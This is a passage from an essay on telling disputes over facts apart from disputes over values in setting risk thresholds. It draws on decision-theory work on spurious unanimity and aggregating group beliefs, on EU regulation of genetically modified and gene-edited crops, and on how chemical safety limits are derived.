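People can also agree on a verdict while disagreeing about both the likely consequences and their value. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor country with old traditions of farming and handicraft. An international organisation offers to build it a bridge to a richer neighbour that is modernising fast, and all the citizens want the bridge. One group expects it to bring in many foreign goods and people, and hopes that this will end a way of life the group considers backward. Everyone else values that way of life and expects the bridge to add some convenience without threatening it, because the country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses.

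In an example with invented numbers, one group, the modernisers, give the flood of change a probability of 0.9 and a value of +1, and the survival of the old ways a probability of 0.1 and a value of −1. The other group, the traditionalists, reverse both the probabilities and the values. Without the bridge, everyone gets 0. Both groups expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.8 from the bridge. But if an official averages the groups' probabilities and values separately, each outcome has a probability of 0.5 and a value of 0. The bridge is then worth 0, so the averages give no reason to build it.

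Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. He uses it against the Pareto principle, a basic assumption of welfare economics, which holds that society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. In his view, a bare preference gives an outside observer no reason to share it. The observer has to look at people's reasons, and here those reasons are opposed. Mongin concludes only that the citizens' agreement is no argument for building the bridge, not that the organisation should refuse to build it.

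He separates this from the question of who has the right to decide. He thinks spurious agreement is probably a problem for democracy too, but not serious enough to call democratic decisions into question. A parliament that voted unanimously for an AI risk threshold could therefore have the right to impose it even if its members' reasons were incompatible, but the unanimous vote would be poor evidence that the threshold was a good one.

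The swap test exposes this kind of agreement as easily as it diagnoses a dispute. With the traditionalists' probabilities, the modernisers would expect −0.8 and oppose the bridge. The same thing would happen if both groups learned which outcome was coming, since one of them would then want to cancel the project. Nor are such cases rare. Mongin shows that if two people's probabilities differ at all, and there is even one pair of outcomes that they rank in opposite orders, it is possible to construct infinitely many choices on which they agree for opposite reasons. (This assumes that events can be divided into ever less likely ones, as in the standard theory he uses.)

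Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give another example. Two men are considering a duel. Each assigns a value of 1 to winning, 0 to calling it off and −5 to losing, which is fatal, so each would want to fight only if he thought his chance of winning was above five in six. Each puts his own chance at 85% or more, so both want to fight, although they cannot both be right. A bystander who averages their beliefs gives each man an even chance, and the average of the two men's values is −2 whoever wins, so the bystander would call the duel off. Gilboa and colleagues credit the general point to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who noted in 1968 that a panel of experts may all prefer one option even though their average probabilities and average values favour another. Raiffa thought the averages were the better guide.

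Mongin believes that spurious unanimity can arise even when nobody is uncertain. In another version of the story, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. "Cynics" want the old way of life destroyed but dislike the added convenience, because they fear that poor people who are better off will demand more political power. "Sentimentalists" want the convenience but regret the loss of tradition. Each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it dislikes, so both support the bridge.

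This version is less persuasive as an objection to the Pareto principle. Suppose the cynics value the two effects at +3 and −1, and the sentimentalists at −1 and +3. Both totals are +2, and so is the total of the averages. When people share the same probabilities, averaging their values can never turn a unanimous yes into a no. Mongin could reply that taking an average already goes beyond the citizens' own reasons. Still, an official who ignored the cynics and sentimentalists would be overruling people who understood exactly what they were getting, which was not true of the duellists.

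### Can a group combine its beliefs and values?

A committee that sets a risk threshold must combine its members' views into one set of probabilities and one set of severities. Economists have proved several theorems about when this is possible. These theorems take into account how strongly each person cares, whereas Arrow's theorem uses only people's rankings.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, considered groups that form their beliefs only from members' beliefs and their values only from members' values. They also required that the group hold any belief all its members share, and that it never choose an option when everyone would prefer another available option. They proved that the only procedures that meet all these conditions are dictatorial about beliefs, meaning the group adopts one member's probabilities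 and ignores everyone else's.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result in a different way. He assumed that the individuals and an observer who speaks for society all maximise expected utility, and that people's probabilities and utilities vary enough that, roughly, nobody's are just a mixture of other people's. If the Pareto principle requires the observer only to follow every unanimous strict preference, the observer has to copy either one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. Under a stronger version, which also covers cases where some people are indifferent, no such observer can exist. Without the assumption about variety, less extreme solutions are sometimes possible.

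Spurious unanimity, where people agree for opposite reasons, causes the trouble. Mongin explains in his paper on the bridge that the proof applies the Pareto principle to at least one case of this kind and at least one where people agree for the same reasons. If the observer is allowed to ignore the spurious case, the proof fails.

Gilboa and colleagues apply the Pareto principle only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. They proved that society meets this condition exactly when its probabilities are a weighted sum of individuals' probabilities and its utilities are a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. The theorem assumes that society and all its members maximise expected utility. It places almost no restrictions on the weights, so further conditions are needed to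 stop one person from getting all the weight. But it shows that a committee can combine its members' views without a dictator, so long as it is willing to overrule agreements like the duellists'.

The problem remains even if people can be vague about probabilities. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studied people who take many probability distributions seriously but find some more plausible than others. If their tastes are diverse enough and society follows the ordinary Pareto principle, society has to ignore someone's preferences unless everybody agrees on at least one most plausible distribution. Even a slight difference between the distributions people find most plausible can lead to this result.

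Sharing the same range of probabilities isn't enough either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes two politicians, Ann and Bob, who are considering a reform. In one possible future the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other it gives Ann −70 and Bob 30. The status quo gives both of them 0. They agree that the probability of the future that favours Ann is between 0.2 and 0.8. Ann won't say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because she would expect +10 from the reform if the probability were 0.8. Bob won't say so either, because he would expect +10 if it were 0.2. Yet the average of their values is −20 in both futures, so the reform is worse on average whatever the probability. Ann and Bob both reserve judgement, but each has a different end of the range in mind. Two AI assessors who both say that the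 evidence is too weak to rule out a release could also be thinking of opposite ends of a shared range.

Averaging also has difficulties, because even a unanimous probability can mislead. For this reason, Mongin rejects a version of the Pareto principle that applies only when people agree on both probabilities and values. For example, two people might each draw a ball from an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Anyone who drew a white ball will answer "odd", because the other person probably drew a black one. If both answer "odd", the observer can work out that both drew white and that the total is two, which is even. Averaging their probabilities would still favour "odd". They would correct themselves if they heard each other's answers,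 so a committee whose members have different evidence should let them share it before it combines their estimates.

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, objects to ordinary averages for another reason. Under some mild conditions, a group that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs on new evidence as a Bayesian would must combine its members' values by a weighted sum but their beliefs by a geometric average, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. The choice of average makes no difference in the bridge example, because both methods give each outcome a probability of 0.5.

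A simpler reason for a committee to ask its members for p and v separately is that different people may deserve more influence over each. A virologist can probably estimate the chance of an epidemic better than an accountant can, but has no special claim to decide how many dollars of damage are as bad as one death. If the committee only counts votes for or against a release, it cannot give the virologist more influence over p without also giving them more influence over v.

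### Values as something to be unsure about

Some philosophers would treat a disagreement about values much like one about facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts but is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers. MacAskill and colleagues would have her assign a credence, or degree of belief, to each moral theory she takes seriously. For each option, she would multiply each theory's credence by how strongly that theory favours the option, then add up the results. She would choose the option with the highest total.

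The same method could turn the disagreement over v for manipulation into a disagreement over a probability. Suppose an official accepts A's probabilities but thinks there is a 40% chance that B is right about the severity of manipulation and a 60% chance that A is. The expected severity is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Manipulation then contributes 0.8, the total is 1.3, and the official accepts the release. If the official thought B had a 60% chance of being right, the total would be 1.7 and the official would reject it.

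MacAskill and colleagues support this approach with the case of Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is sure that it would be wrong to eat a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons in the morally relevant sense. She can't tell whether she is unsure because she knows too little about what chickens experience or because she doesn't know which experiences make something a person. They argue that it would be odd if she had to find out which kind of uncertainty she had before she could decide whether to eat the chicken. They answer the objection that moral truths are not matters of chance by noting that the 1,000th digit of pi isn't either, yet someone who hasn't calculated it can sensibly pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the digit is 7.

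This is a good argument about how one person should decide, but Sophie still has a reason to care about the source of her doubt, because it affects whom she should consult next. A biologist may be able to tell her what chickens feel, but has no particular authority on what makes something a person.

A dispute between two people also differs from one person's doubt. If A has a 5% credence in B's view of manipulation and B has a 95% credence in it, their expected severities are 1 and 19. With their original probabilities, A's total is 0.6 and B's is 2.9, and they disagree as firmly as before. Moral argument might bring them closer, but counting manipulated voters will not. MacAskill and colleagues deliberately leave aside how far people should change their moral beliefs when others disagree, and mostly leave aside which credences they should start with. Their method therefore helps an official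 who is torn between the two views more than it helps A and B.

Even the official may struggle to put different theories on one scale. MacAskill and colleagues compare a world of 100 humans with a world of 100 humans and 800 other animals, using two theories. One values only humans, and the other values all sentient creatures, with an animal's life worth half as much as a human's. It seems natural to value the first world at 100 on both theories, and the second at 100 on the humans-only theory and 500 on the other. To keep the animal-friendly theory from having too much influence, someone could rescale it so that its best and worst options are as far apart as those of the humans-only theory. MacAskill and colleagues reject this kind of rescaling as a general account of how theories compare. Here, it would make the 100 humans worth only 20 on the animal-friendly theory, as if caring about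 animals meant caring less about people.

A and B are easy to compare because they differ about only one outcome and agree that an attack counts for 500. Other theories have no such agreed value. MacAskill and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, in which someone unsure whether to maximise total or average happiness could increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. If one unit of total happiness counts the same as one unit of average happiness, they should do it unless they are more than 99.9999999916% sure that only the average matters. Hedden considers this crazy and doubts that any other choice of units would solve the problem.

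MacAskill and colleagues answer that many comparisons are still possible, and they offer fallback methods for the rest. When theories have no common unit, they would rescale each theory's scores to have the same variance. When a theory gives only a ranking, they would use a points system of the kind that violates one of Arrow's conditions. These are reasonable ways to reach a decision, but an official who uses them to assign a severity to manipulation has made another contestable value judgement and should say so.

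### Where the test breaks down

The swap test works only if both sides consider the same list of outcomes. A severity of 0 in A's sum could mean that A considered manipulation and dismissed it, or that A never considered it and someone else entered the 0. If A would give it a severity of 20 as soon as B raised it, the problem was an oversight, and one conversation would fix it. The test cannot help with an outcome that neither side has imagined.

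Two people can also use the same label for different outcomes. A may take "large-scale manipulation" to mean advertising that works unusually well, while B takes it to mean a secret campaign to swing an election. If both put the probability at 0.10, they are estimating different events, even though they appear to agree about probability and disagree about severity. A might be as alarmed as B by such a campaign but think it much less likely. So before exchanging estimates, both sides need to describe each outcome in enough detail that they could agree afterwards whether it had happened.

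Absolute prohibitions cause a different problem. Suppose B believes that no benefit could justify manipulating the public, and so assigns it infinite severity. B's total is then infinite whenever the probability of manipulation is above zero. The test correctly shows that the dispute is about valuation, because B's verdict stays the same at any probability above zero. But it can no longer measure how much each kind of disagreement contributes to the gap, and B would have to reject almost any model, since hardly any has zero chance of being used this way.

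MacAskill and colleagues face the same difficulty with Doug, who could save ten lives by telling a lie and is 99% sure that he should. If he gives 1% credence to a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, that is enough to rule out the lie. If he also gives a tiny credence to a theory on which letting people die is infinitely wrong, the calculation has no answer. They note that infinite values cause similar trouble in ordinary decision theory, and that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution there. One of their suggestions is to have an absolute prohibition only rank the options, so that lying comes below every permitted option but not by any particular amount.

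A risk threshold is often clearer if the prohibition is taken out of the sum. B could demand that the probability of manipulation stay below one in 1,000, whatever the total for everything else. A and B could then argue about that limit and about whether the model meets it. This would not satisfy B if B objects to an act rather than an outcome. A rule that a company must never design a model to deceive its users applies even if the deception would harm nobody, so it has no p or v to swap.

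People may also misreport their own views. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, points out how hard it is to show that something has no effect. In his example, an opponent of apple juice might argue before a "science court", a proposed panel of scientific judges for disputes over facts, that drinking five gallons of it a year is harmful. If the opponent really objects to something else, such as the way orchards treat their workers, they can prolong the argument about health for years, because nobody can quite prove that the juice is harmless. Anyone who took the opponent's stated probabilities at face value would mistake this for a dispute about facts.

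The reverse can also happen. Suppose A has said for years that chatbots cannot manipulate people on a large scale. When the evidence starts to go against this claim, A says that persuasion isn't a harm anyway. A is now assigning a severity of 0 to protect the old claim about probability, and the swap test will indicate a conflict of values that might disappear if A could admit the mistake without embarrassment. This is harder to do if both sides have to write down their severities before they see any estimates. It also helps to ask A about a similar case, such as a foreign broadcaster that manipulates the same number of people. If A calls that a grave attack on the country, the 0 probably isn't A's real view. A may have a good reason for treating the chatbot differently, but will have to explain it.

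## How did regulators of genetically modified crops handle disputes over what counts as harm?

European regulators mostly treated disputes over harm from genetically modified crops as disputes over evidence. Until 2015, EU law did not let member states ban the cultivation of an approved crop on grounds other than safety.

The crops at issue in the 1990s were mainly oilseed rape and maize. Some varieties tolerated a weedkiller that kills most other plants, so a farmer could spray the whole field without hurting the crop. Others made their own insecticide.

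### A duty to avoid "adverse effects"

Directive 90/220, which the European Community adopted in 1990, required governments to avoid "adverse effects" from GM organisms but did not define the phrase. Levidow (2001) points out in *Precautionary uncertainty* that the directive also left open who had to supply the evidence. A company applied in one member state, and if that state was in favour, it sent the file to all the others, which could object. Each government therefore had to apply the undefined phrase to the same file.

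Officials disagreed about whether science alone could define harm. Levidow quotes the chair of a subcommittee that advised the European Commission on the environmental effects of GM crops, who held that the definition of adverse effects was purely scientific. A Commission environment official thought it also involved legal and political judgement. The official was right, because ecologists can count the weeds that survive spraying, but the count does not determine whether their survival is a harm.

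The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), which replaced the first law, gave assessors more detail about what counts as harm. Annex II, as later amended, lists some possible adverse effects, such as a decline in biodiversity or the spread of antibiotic resistance, but the list is open-ended. The annex also covers indirect effects, including those from changes in how farmers manage a crop, which is mostly how a weedkiller-tolerant plant would affect wildlife. It leaves the question of how far indirect effects should count to later guidance.

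The law requires assessors to rate how serious each effect would be, assuming it happens (v in the threshold formula), and to estimate its likelihood (p) separately, but it does not specify what v should be.

### Resistant weeds and lost insecticides

In 1994 Plant Genetic Systems applied to sell oilseed rape that tolerated the weedkiller glufosinate. The tolerance could spread if seeds left in the soil came up as weeds in the next crop, or if pollen fertilised wild relatives. The company called the likelihood of transfer to other species "extremely low" and the consequences "negligible".

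Britain, which handled the application first, classed resistant weeds as an agricultural rather than an environmental problem, because farmers could kill them with a different weedkiller. French advisers classed them as "socio-economic consequences". Denmark objected because it wanted to keep its groundwater drinkable, and Austria because it saw organic farming as the model for its future. Neither would assume a crop was harmless if it led farmers to spray more or deprived them of a milder way to control weeds.

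Britain had in effect given resistant weeds a harm value (v) of about zero, so their probability hardly mattered. Levidow makes the same point about the company's risk assessment, where predicting the weeds was less important because they were considered acceptable.

Later research changed the estimates of the probability, p. Some viable pollen travelled up to 2 km. Crosses between oilseed rape and its weedy relatives were feeble at first, as the company had expected, but in Danish and French experiments their descendants regained much of their fertility after breeding with the weed again. When researchers grew varieties that tolerated different weedkillers side by side, some of the offspring tolerated both. The Commission's scientific committee still concluded that farmers could control any resistant plants by conventional methods. It did not regard these plants as an adverse effect, but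 it recommended a programme to monitor them.

In November 1997, after public protests, France withheld its signature from the approval it had originally recommended. It cited the new data on crosses with weeds, but the data could justify a delay only if resistant weeds counted as environmental harm, which France had previously denied. France had changed both its estimate of the probability and its view of what counted as harm, but someone who read only its official reasons would have noticed only the change in probability.

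The dispute over insect-resistant maize followed a similar course. The Swiss company Ciba-Geigy had given its maize a gene for a toxin from *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), a bacterium that organic farmers spray on crops as an insecticide. If maize made the toxin all season, insects might evolve resistance to it, and the sprays would stop working. Even the companies acknowledged that this could happen. France, which was responsible for the application, argued that resistance would not be an adverse environmental effect because farmers could go back to chemical insecticides. Austria saw having to go back to chemicals as the harm.

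Levidow draws a more radical conclusion from these cases, that people's values influence which facts anyone looks for. In Britain, the agriculture ministry paid for research on stray rape plants inside fields, and the environment ministry paid for research on those outside. Risk assessors treated the two populations as separate until someone tested this and found that they constantly exchanged seeds and pollen. Levidow's conclusion is a problem for the swap test, because a government that doesn't count resistant weeds as harm has little reason to estimate how many there will be, and so may have no p to swap. But the facts are still not a matter of opinion, since the distance researchers measured the pollen travelling was the same for the Danes as for the British.

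### Compared with what?

Lacewings are insects whose larvae eat crop pests. In a Swiss laboratory study, 62% of lacewing larvae died when they ate caterpillars raised on Bt maize, against 37% of a control group that ate caterpillars raised on ordinary maize. The Commission's committee had reason to doubt the result because so many of the control group died and nobody had repeated the experiment in a field. Levidow replies that the committee had not objected to studies with even higher control death rates when those studies found no harm.

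The committee also changed its comparison. It had earlier found that one company's Bt maize posed no risk to plant-eating insects. After the Swiss study, it wrote that any harm to insects from another company's Bt maize would be less than the harm from conventional insecticides. But few European farmers sprayed their maize with these insecticides. Bt maize could therefore be better for lacewings than a sprayed field but worse than a typical unsprayed field, and a more careful laboratory study could not determine which was the right baseline.

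The 2001 directive tells assessors to compare a GM plant with the unmodified plant it comes from, and with that plant's use "under corresponding situations". This rules out comparing GM maize with a meadow. But farmers use ordinary maize in many ways, and the directive does not specify whether the comparison should be with the heaviest sprayer in the district, the average farmer or the organic farm next door. (The developers of frontier AI have a similar choice between fixed and moving baselines.)

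### The Farm Scale Evaluations

The British government tried to settle the argument about farmland wildlife with an experiment. In 1999 the industry agreed not to grow weedkiller-tolerant GM crops commercially in Britain until a publicly funded trial, the Farm Scale Evaluations, was complete. The researchers used about 60 fields each for spring-sown beet, maize and oilseed rape. In each field, the farmer grew a conventional variety with the usual weed control on one half, and a GM variety sprayed with the weedkiller it tolerated on the other. Because both halves had the same farmer, soil and weather, the researchers could attribute consistent differences between them to the way the farmer controlled weeds.

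The results appeared in October 2003 in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*. Late in the season, weeds in the GM halves of beet and rape fields weighed between a sixth and a third as much as those in the conventional halves, and shed fewer seeds in about the same proportion. Afterwards, the soil in the GM halves held about 20% fewer weed seeds. In maize, the GM halves had 82% more weed growth and 87% more weed seed.

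Insects that fed on weeds, visited their flowers or hunted among them were generally more common where there were more weeds. Bees and butterflies, for example, were less common in GM beet, which had fewer weeds. Springtails, which feed on decaying matter, were more common under GM management in all three crops, probably because the weeds there were larger when the spray killed them.

Results from a fourth trial, on rape sown in autumn, came out in 2005. The total quantity of weeds differed little between the two halves, but the GM halves had about a third as much broad-leaved weed by weight and three times as much grass. Bees and butterflies, which need flowers, were scarcer there in July. From the same data, someone who adds up all the weeds will find almost no effect, while someone who counts only the flowering ones will find a large effect.

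The GM maize had done well partly because of the weedkiller used on the conventional maize it was compared with. On about three-quarters of the maize fields, the farmer had treated the conventional half with atrazine, which is effective and long-lasting. That was normal practice at the time, but the EU was about to withdraw atrazine because it contaminated groundwater.

In a 2004 paper in *Nature*, Joe Perry, the trial's statistician, and colleagues reanalysed the data. They found that weeds were much scarcer where farmers had applied atrazine before the weeds came up. Only four of the fields they analysed had received no atrazine or related chemicals on the conventional half, so the team had to forecast what farmers would do after the ban. They predicted that conventional maize fields would become weedier, reducing but not eliminating the advantage of GM maize.

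This answered a question about p, or at least improved the estimate, but left open which baseline to use. If weed growth in the conventional maize is set at 100, growth in the GM maize was 182. The forecast raises the conventional figure but leaves it below 182. An organic maize field, which the trial did not include, might have scored 500 (an invented figure). A person who thinks British farming should become organic would compare 182 with 500 and see a loss, while someone who expects most farmers to go on spraying would compare it with the conventional figure and see a gain.

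In March 2004 the British government opposed the cultivation of the GM beet and rape and accepted the maize subject to conditions. Bayer, which made the maize, withdrew it within weeks, complaining about the conditions. The government had rejected the beet and rape because of what happened to weeds inside the field, an effect it would have classed as agricultural ten years earlier.

The trial showed that the effect came from the weedkiller and its timing. The inserted gene mattered because it allowed farmers to spray differently. The trial left some factual questions open, such as what would happen to bird numbers over several decades. It also could not establish that having fewer weeds is bad. Farmers pay to get rid of weeds, and they don't need permission to switch from one conventional crop to another, which can also change the number of weeds in a field.

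People who regard the loss of weeds as harm may also have different reasons for doing so. *The Idea of Precaution* sets out several ethical positions on who or what can be harmed. If only humans matter for their own sake, a decline in skylarks is a harm only to the extent that it leaves people worse off. If every living thing matters for its own sake, the decline also harms the skylarks themselves, and losing the weeds is in principle a harm to the weeds.

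### Deciding in advance what counts

Some scientists concluded that regulators should define harm before they commission any research. Olivier Sanvido and colleagues proposed criteria for ecological harm in 2012. In *Towards a more open debate about values in decision-making on agricultural biotechnology*, Devos, Sanvido and colleagues (2014) argue that the European dispute over genetically modified crops is mainly about values, and that more research will not resolve it. They say there was already so much science that each side could find facts to suit it.

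They want the officials who make the final decision to specify what to protect, where and for how long, and how much change is acceptable. Assessors would then turn these goals into measurable quantities. Suppose a government decides to protect birds that eat weed seeds, and treats a drop of more than 10% in the number of seeds in the soil as harm. The 20% drop after GM beet would then count as harm, but the same drop would not if the government had chosen 30%. An official who chooses the threshold before the experiment cannot adjust it afterward to get the desired result.

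In 2010, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses GM crops for the EU, introduced "limits of concern". *Limits of Concern* describes these as a way to separate effects that could cause environmental harm from those that are unlikely to. A companion article, *Are Limits of Concern a useful concept*, found that definitions of harm were still mostly missing. It attributes much of the controversy over insect-resistant maize to disagreement over what would count as harm to butterflies and other species that the maize's toxin was not meant to kill.

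Deciding who should choose the limit is harder. Devos and colleagues assign the choice to officials who interpret laws and policies, but complain that in practice an unrepresentative minority has dominated European decisions. Stirling and colleagues would involve the people affected from the start, because what a community values determines what an assessment should measure. They warn that if assessors measure something else, people are unlikely to accept the product, whatever the results. Officials and communities may well choose different limits, but a published limit of 10% at least gives opponents a specific figure to dispute.

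### Bans, trade law and the opt-out

Few governments waited for an agreed definition of harm before acting. A safeguard clause in the 1990 directive let a member state restrict a crop that the EU had approved, and Austria and Luxembourg used it to ban Ciba's maize in 1997. The EU stopped approving new crops in 1998, and in June 1999 several environment ministers declared that they would not vote for any more approvals until the EU had stricter rules.

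In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about restrictions on GM crops in the EU. Skogstad (2011), in *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union*, regards the American complaint as a clear sign of how far the EU and the US had diverged in their approach to GM organisms. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled in the case, usually called *EC-Biotech*, that the EU had caused undue delay by suspending approvals. It also ruled against nine bans by six member states, because none was based on a proper risk assessment. The states could not justify the bans by a lack of evidence, because the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed the crops.

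The panel treated Austria's and Denmark's concerns as relevant without deciding whether GM crops were safe. It accepted that unwanted GM plants and resistant weeds could count as pests, but this brought the bans under a trade agreement on pests and health. That agreement lets each country choose how much protection it wants and requires it to base its measures on a risk assessment. In terms of the formula, a country could choose a low T, but it still had to show how the crop could lead to the harm, and a dislike of intensive farming was not enough.

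Norway, which is outside the EU, had already taken a different approach. Its Gene Technology Act of 1993 requires the production and use of GM organisms to be ethically justifiable. Officials deciding whether to approve a release must also give significant weight to whether it benefits society and promotes sustainable development. They can therefore reject a safe crop because it offers too little benefit. These tests are vague, and two honest officials could apply them differently. But they let an official who thinks a crop is pointless say so directly, instead of looking for a flaw in a feeding study.

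Since 2015, EU Directive 2015/412 has let member states restrict or ban the cultivation of an approved GM crop on grounds such as land use, socio-economic impact, farm policy or the wish to keep GM material out of other products. The European Food Safety Authority still assesses whether the crop is safe, and a state's reasons must not conflict with the EU's environmental risk assessment.

The line between the permitted grounds and EFSA's risk assessment is not entirely clear, because the grounds include environmental policy objectives, as long as these are distinct from the risks that EFSA assesses. For example, a country might want to keep traditional farming because it is good for local wildlife. It is then unclear whether the loss of weeds in a beet field belongs to that policy or to the risk assessment, which is much the same question that Britain and Denmark disagreed about in the 1990s.

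EU governments rarely had to explain what harm they objected to. Under a transitional rule, a member state could ask a company to leave its territory out of the approval to grow a genetically modified crop, without giving a reason. By the deadline in October 2015, 17 of the 28 member states had done this for their whole territory and two more for part of theirs (Belgium for Wallonia, and the United Kingdom for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland). The companies did not contest the requests. This ended much of the dispute over cultivation but left almost no record of what the 19 states had considered harmful.

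### Were the values a pretext?

Critics of the bans suspected that governments invoked values or uncertainty to protect their own farmers or to avoid accepting evidence they disliked. Devos, who worked at EFSA, and colleagues give some support to the suspicion about evidence. A state that invoked the safeguard clause had to supply scientific information, and in every case that EFSA evaluated, it found nothing new that would invalidate its earlier conclusions, though it was judging challenges to its own work. Devos and colleagues add that advocates who argue from values often care little about the quality of the studies they cite.

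They also describe strong pressure within the regulatory system to express every concern as factual evidence of a specific risk, which explains the bad science but does not excuse it. Until 2015, a government whose real objection was to intensive farming could not ban a crop on that ground, so it submitted whatever science it could find. One would therefore expect weak evidence from a government with a sincere objection that the rules did not recognise, as well as from one with a pretext.

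A ban on growing GM crops is a poor way to keep out foreign competitors. Europe's cultivation bans did not stop imports of GM soya, which European livestock eat in large quantities, and they mainly affected farmers in the countries that imposed them. The charge of protectionism has more force against the suspension of approvals, which also covered imports. A cultivation ban can still protect particular producers, such as organic farmers who could lose sales if GM pollen reached their crops. These farmers' financial interests and values both favour a ban, and outsiders cannot easily tell which came first.

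A government's objection to a GM crop is better judged by whether it is applied consistently than by the government's motives. Plant breeders have also produced weedkiller-tolerant crops without genetic engineering, and European farmers grow them. A government that bans the GM version because of resistant weeds but ignores the conventionally bred version cannot be worried only about the weeds. It may also object to patents or to the technique itself, but then it should state that objection.

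### The 2026 rules on gene editing

The EU has had to return to these questions because of newer techniques such as gene editing, which can change a plant's DNA at a chosen point without adding anything from a species it could not breed with. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made by new mutagenesis techniques fell under the 2001 directive. The Parliament and the Council of member states adopted separate rules on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, these came into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the old GMO rules cover the plants until then.

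The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) creates two categories of edited plants. Category 1 plants could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, judged by the number and type of changes to their DNA, and are exempt from the GMO rules. All others fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment and an authorisation.

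For category 1 plants, the regulation sets the baseline as what a conventional breeder could produce. The comparison covers the plant, not the way people farm it, and officials who check whether a plant qualifies do not assess its risks. Suppose an edited wheat tolerates drought so well that farmers plough up dry grassland to grow it. Under the 2001 directive, assessors could have treated the lost grassland as an indirect effect. In category 1, nobody has to consider that loss before the wheat goes on sale. Supporters can fairly reply that a conventionally bred wheat with the same trait would lead to the same loss, and that nobody would assess that either. The EU will monitor the environmental, economic and social effects of edited plants, but only once they are in use.

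The regulation also removes the opt-out for category 1, since the opt-out is part of the GMO rules. States keep the opt-out for category 2, on the grounds that growing GM plants has strong national, regional and local dimensions.

Denmark and Austria have largely won the argument about weedkillers that they lost in the 1990s. An edited plant intended to tolerate a weedkiller cannot enter category 1, however small the change to its DNA. According to the regulation's preamble, such crops can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying if farmers manage them badly, which may harm health and the environment. The preamble also cites the EU's aim of reducing pesticide use. Plants designed to make a known insecticide cannot enter category 1 either, because they may harm pollinators and other useful insects.

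According to the same preamble, weeds can become resistant whichever breeding technique is used. Yet the regulation does not cover a conventionally bred plant with the same tolerance, so it repeats the inconsistency in the national bans in a milder form. The exclusion may not affect many plants. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, count 59 studies of weedkiller tolerance in a database of more than 1,000 studies on edited crops.

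Other disputes have shifted from safety to market power and choice. Regnault-Roger and colleagues, who favour lighter rules, say that GMO approval often costs tens of millions of euros, which in effect limits the market to large multinationals. Opponents of lighter rules fear that patents on edited plants will have much the same effect. The regulation requires regular studies of how patents affect seed prices, competition and breeders' access to plants. On the day of the vote, an article in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. The regulation requires labels on seed from category 1 plants but not on food made from those plants.

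The EU has openly postponed one question of value, which is whether gene editing is compatible with organic principles. It bans both categories of gene-edited plants from organic farming, and its stated reason for banning category 1 is that this question needs further consideration. A later evaluation must look at how organic producers and consumers perceive the rules. Until then, shoppers who want to avoid category 1 plants can buy organic food, although it may contain traces that the farmer could not have prevented.

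## Where do value choices enter a chemical safety limit?

Value choices enter a chemical safety limit when assessors decide which effects are harmful and how large a change must be before it matters. Assessors allow for uncertainty in a later step of the calculation, so value choices are easier to tell apart from uncertainty here than in the dispute over genetically modified crops. The usual limit for a chemical in food is a tolerable daily intake, the amount per kilogram of body weight that a person can consume every day for a lifetime without appreciable harm.

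### From an animal experiment to a limit

Most calculations start from animal studies, because toxicologists rarely have good enough data on people. They give groups of rats or mice different doses and compare these groups with one that gets none.

The assessors then identify the critical effect. *Guidance on the assessment of the biological relevance of data* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017) defines this as the adverse effect that occurs at the lowest dose. If a chemical irritates the stomach at 10 milligrams and causes cancer at 50, irritation is the critical effect, even though cancer is much worse. A limit that prevents the irritation should prevent the cancer too. Assessors therefore have to decide whether each effect is adverse, but not how bad it is (the v in the threshold formula), because they can use the dose data to find the critical one.

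Next they choose the benchmark response, the size of change that counts. More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022) say it should mark the point where a change becomes adverse, in *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*. If nobody has established that point, experts have to use their judgement, and if they cannot justify any figure, they should not base a limit on that effect.

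EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, normally uses a 10% increase as the benchmark for an effect that an animal either has or doesn't have, such as a tumour. This is largely because most animal experiments cannot detect a smaller increase. Studies of people are often larger, and *Update of the risk assessment of inorganic arsenic in food* lists assessments that used 1% or 0.5%. Regulators still have to divide the dose by a safety allowance, so a 10% benchmark doesn't mean that they would accept a tumour in one person in ten.

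Statisticians fit a curve to the results and read off the dose that would produce the benchmark response. Because this estimate is imprecise, they take the low end of the range in which the true dose probably lies as the reference point. Older assessments used the highest dose at which an experiment had found no adverse effect. That favoured poor experiments, since a study with few animals can easily miss an effect and so set the reference point too high.

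Finally, the assessors divide by uncertainty factors. They usually allow a factor of 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others:

tolerable daily intake = reference point ÷ (factor 1 × factor 2 × …)

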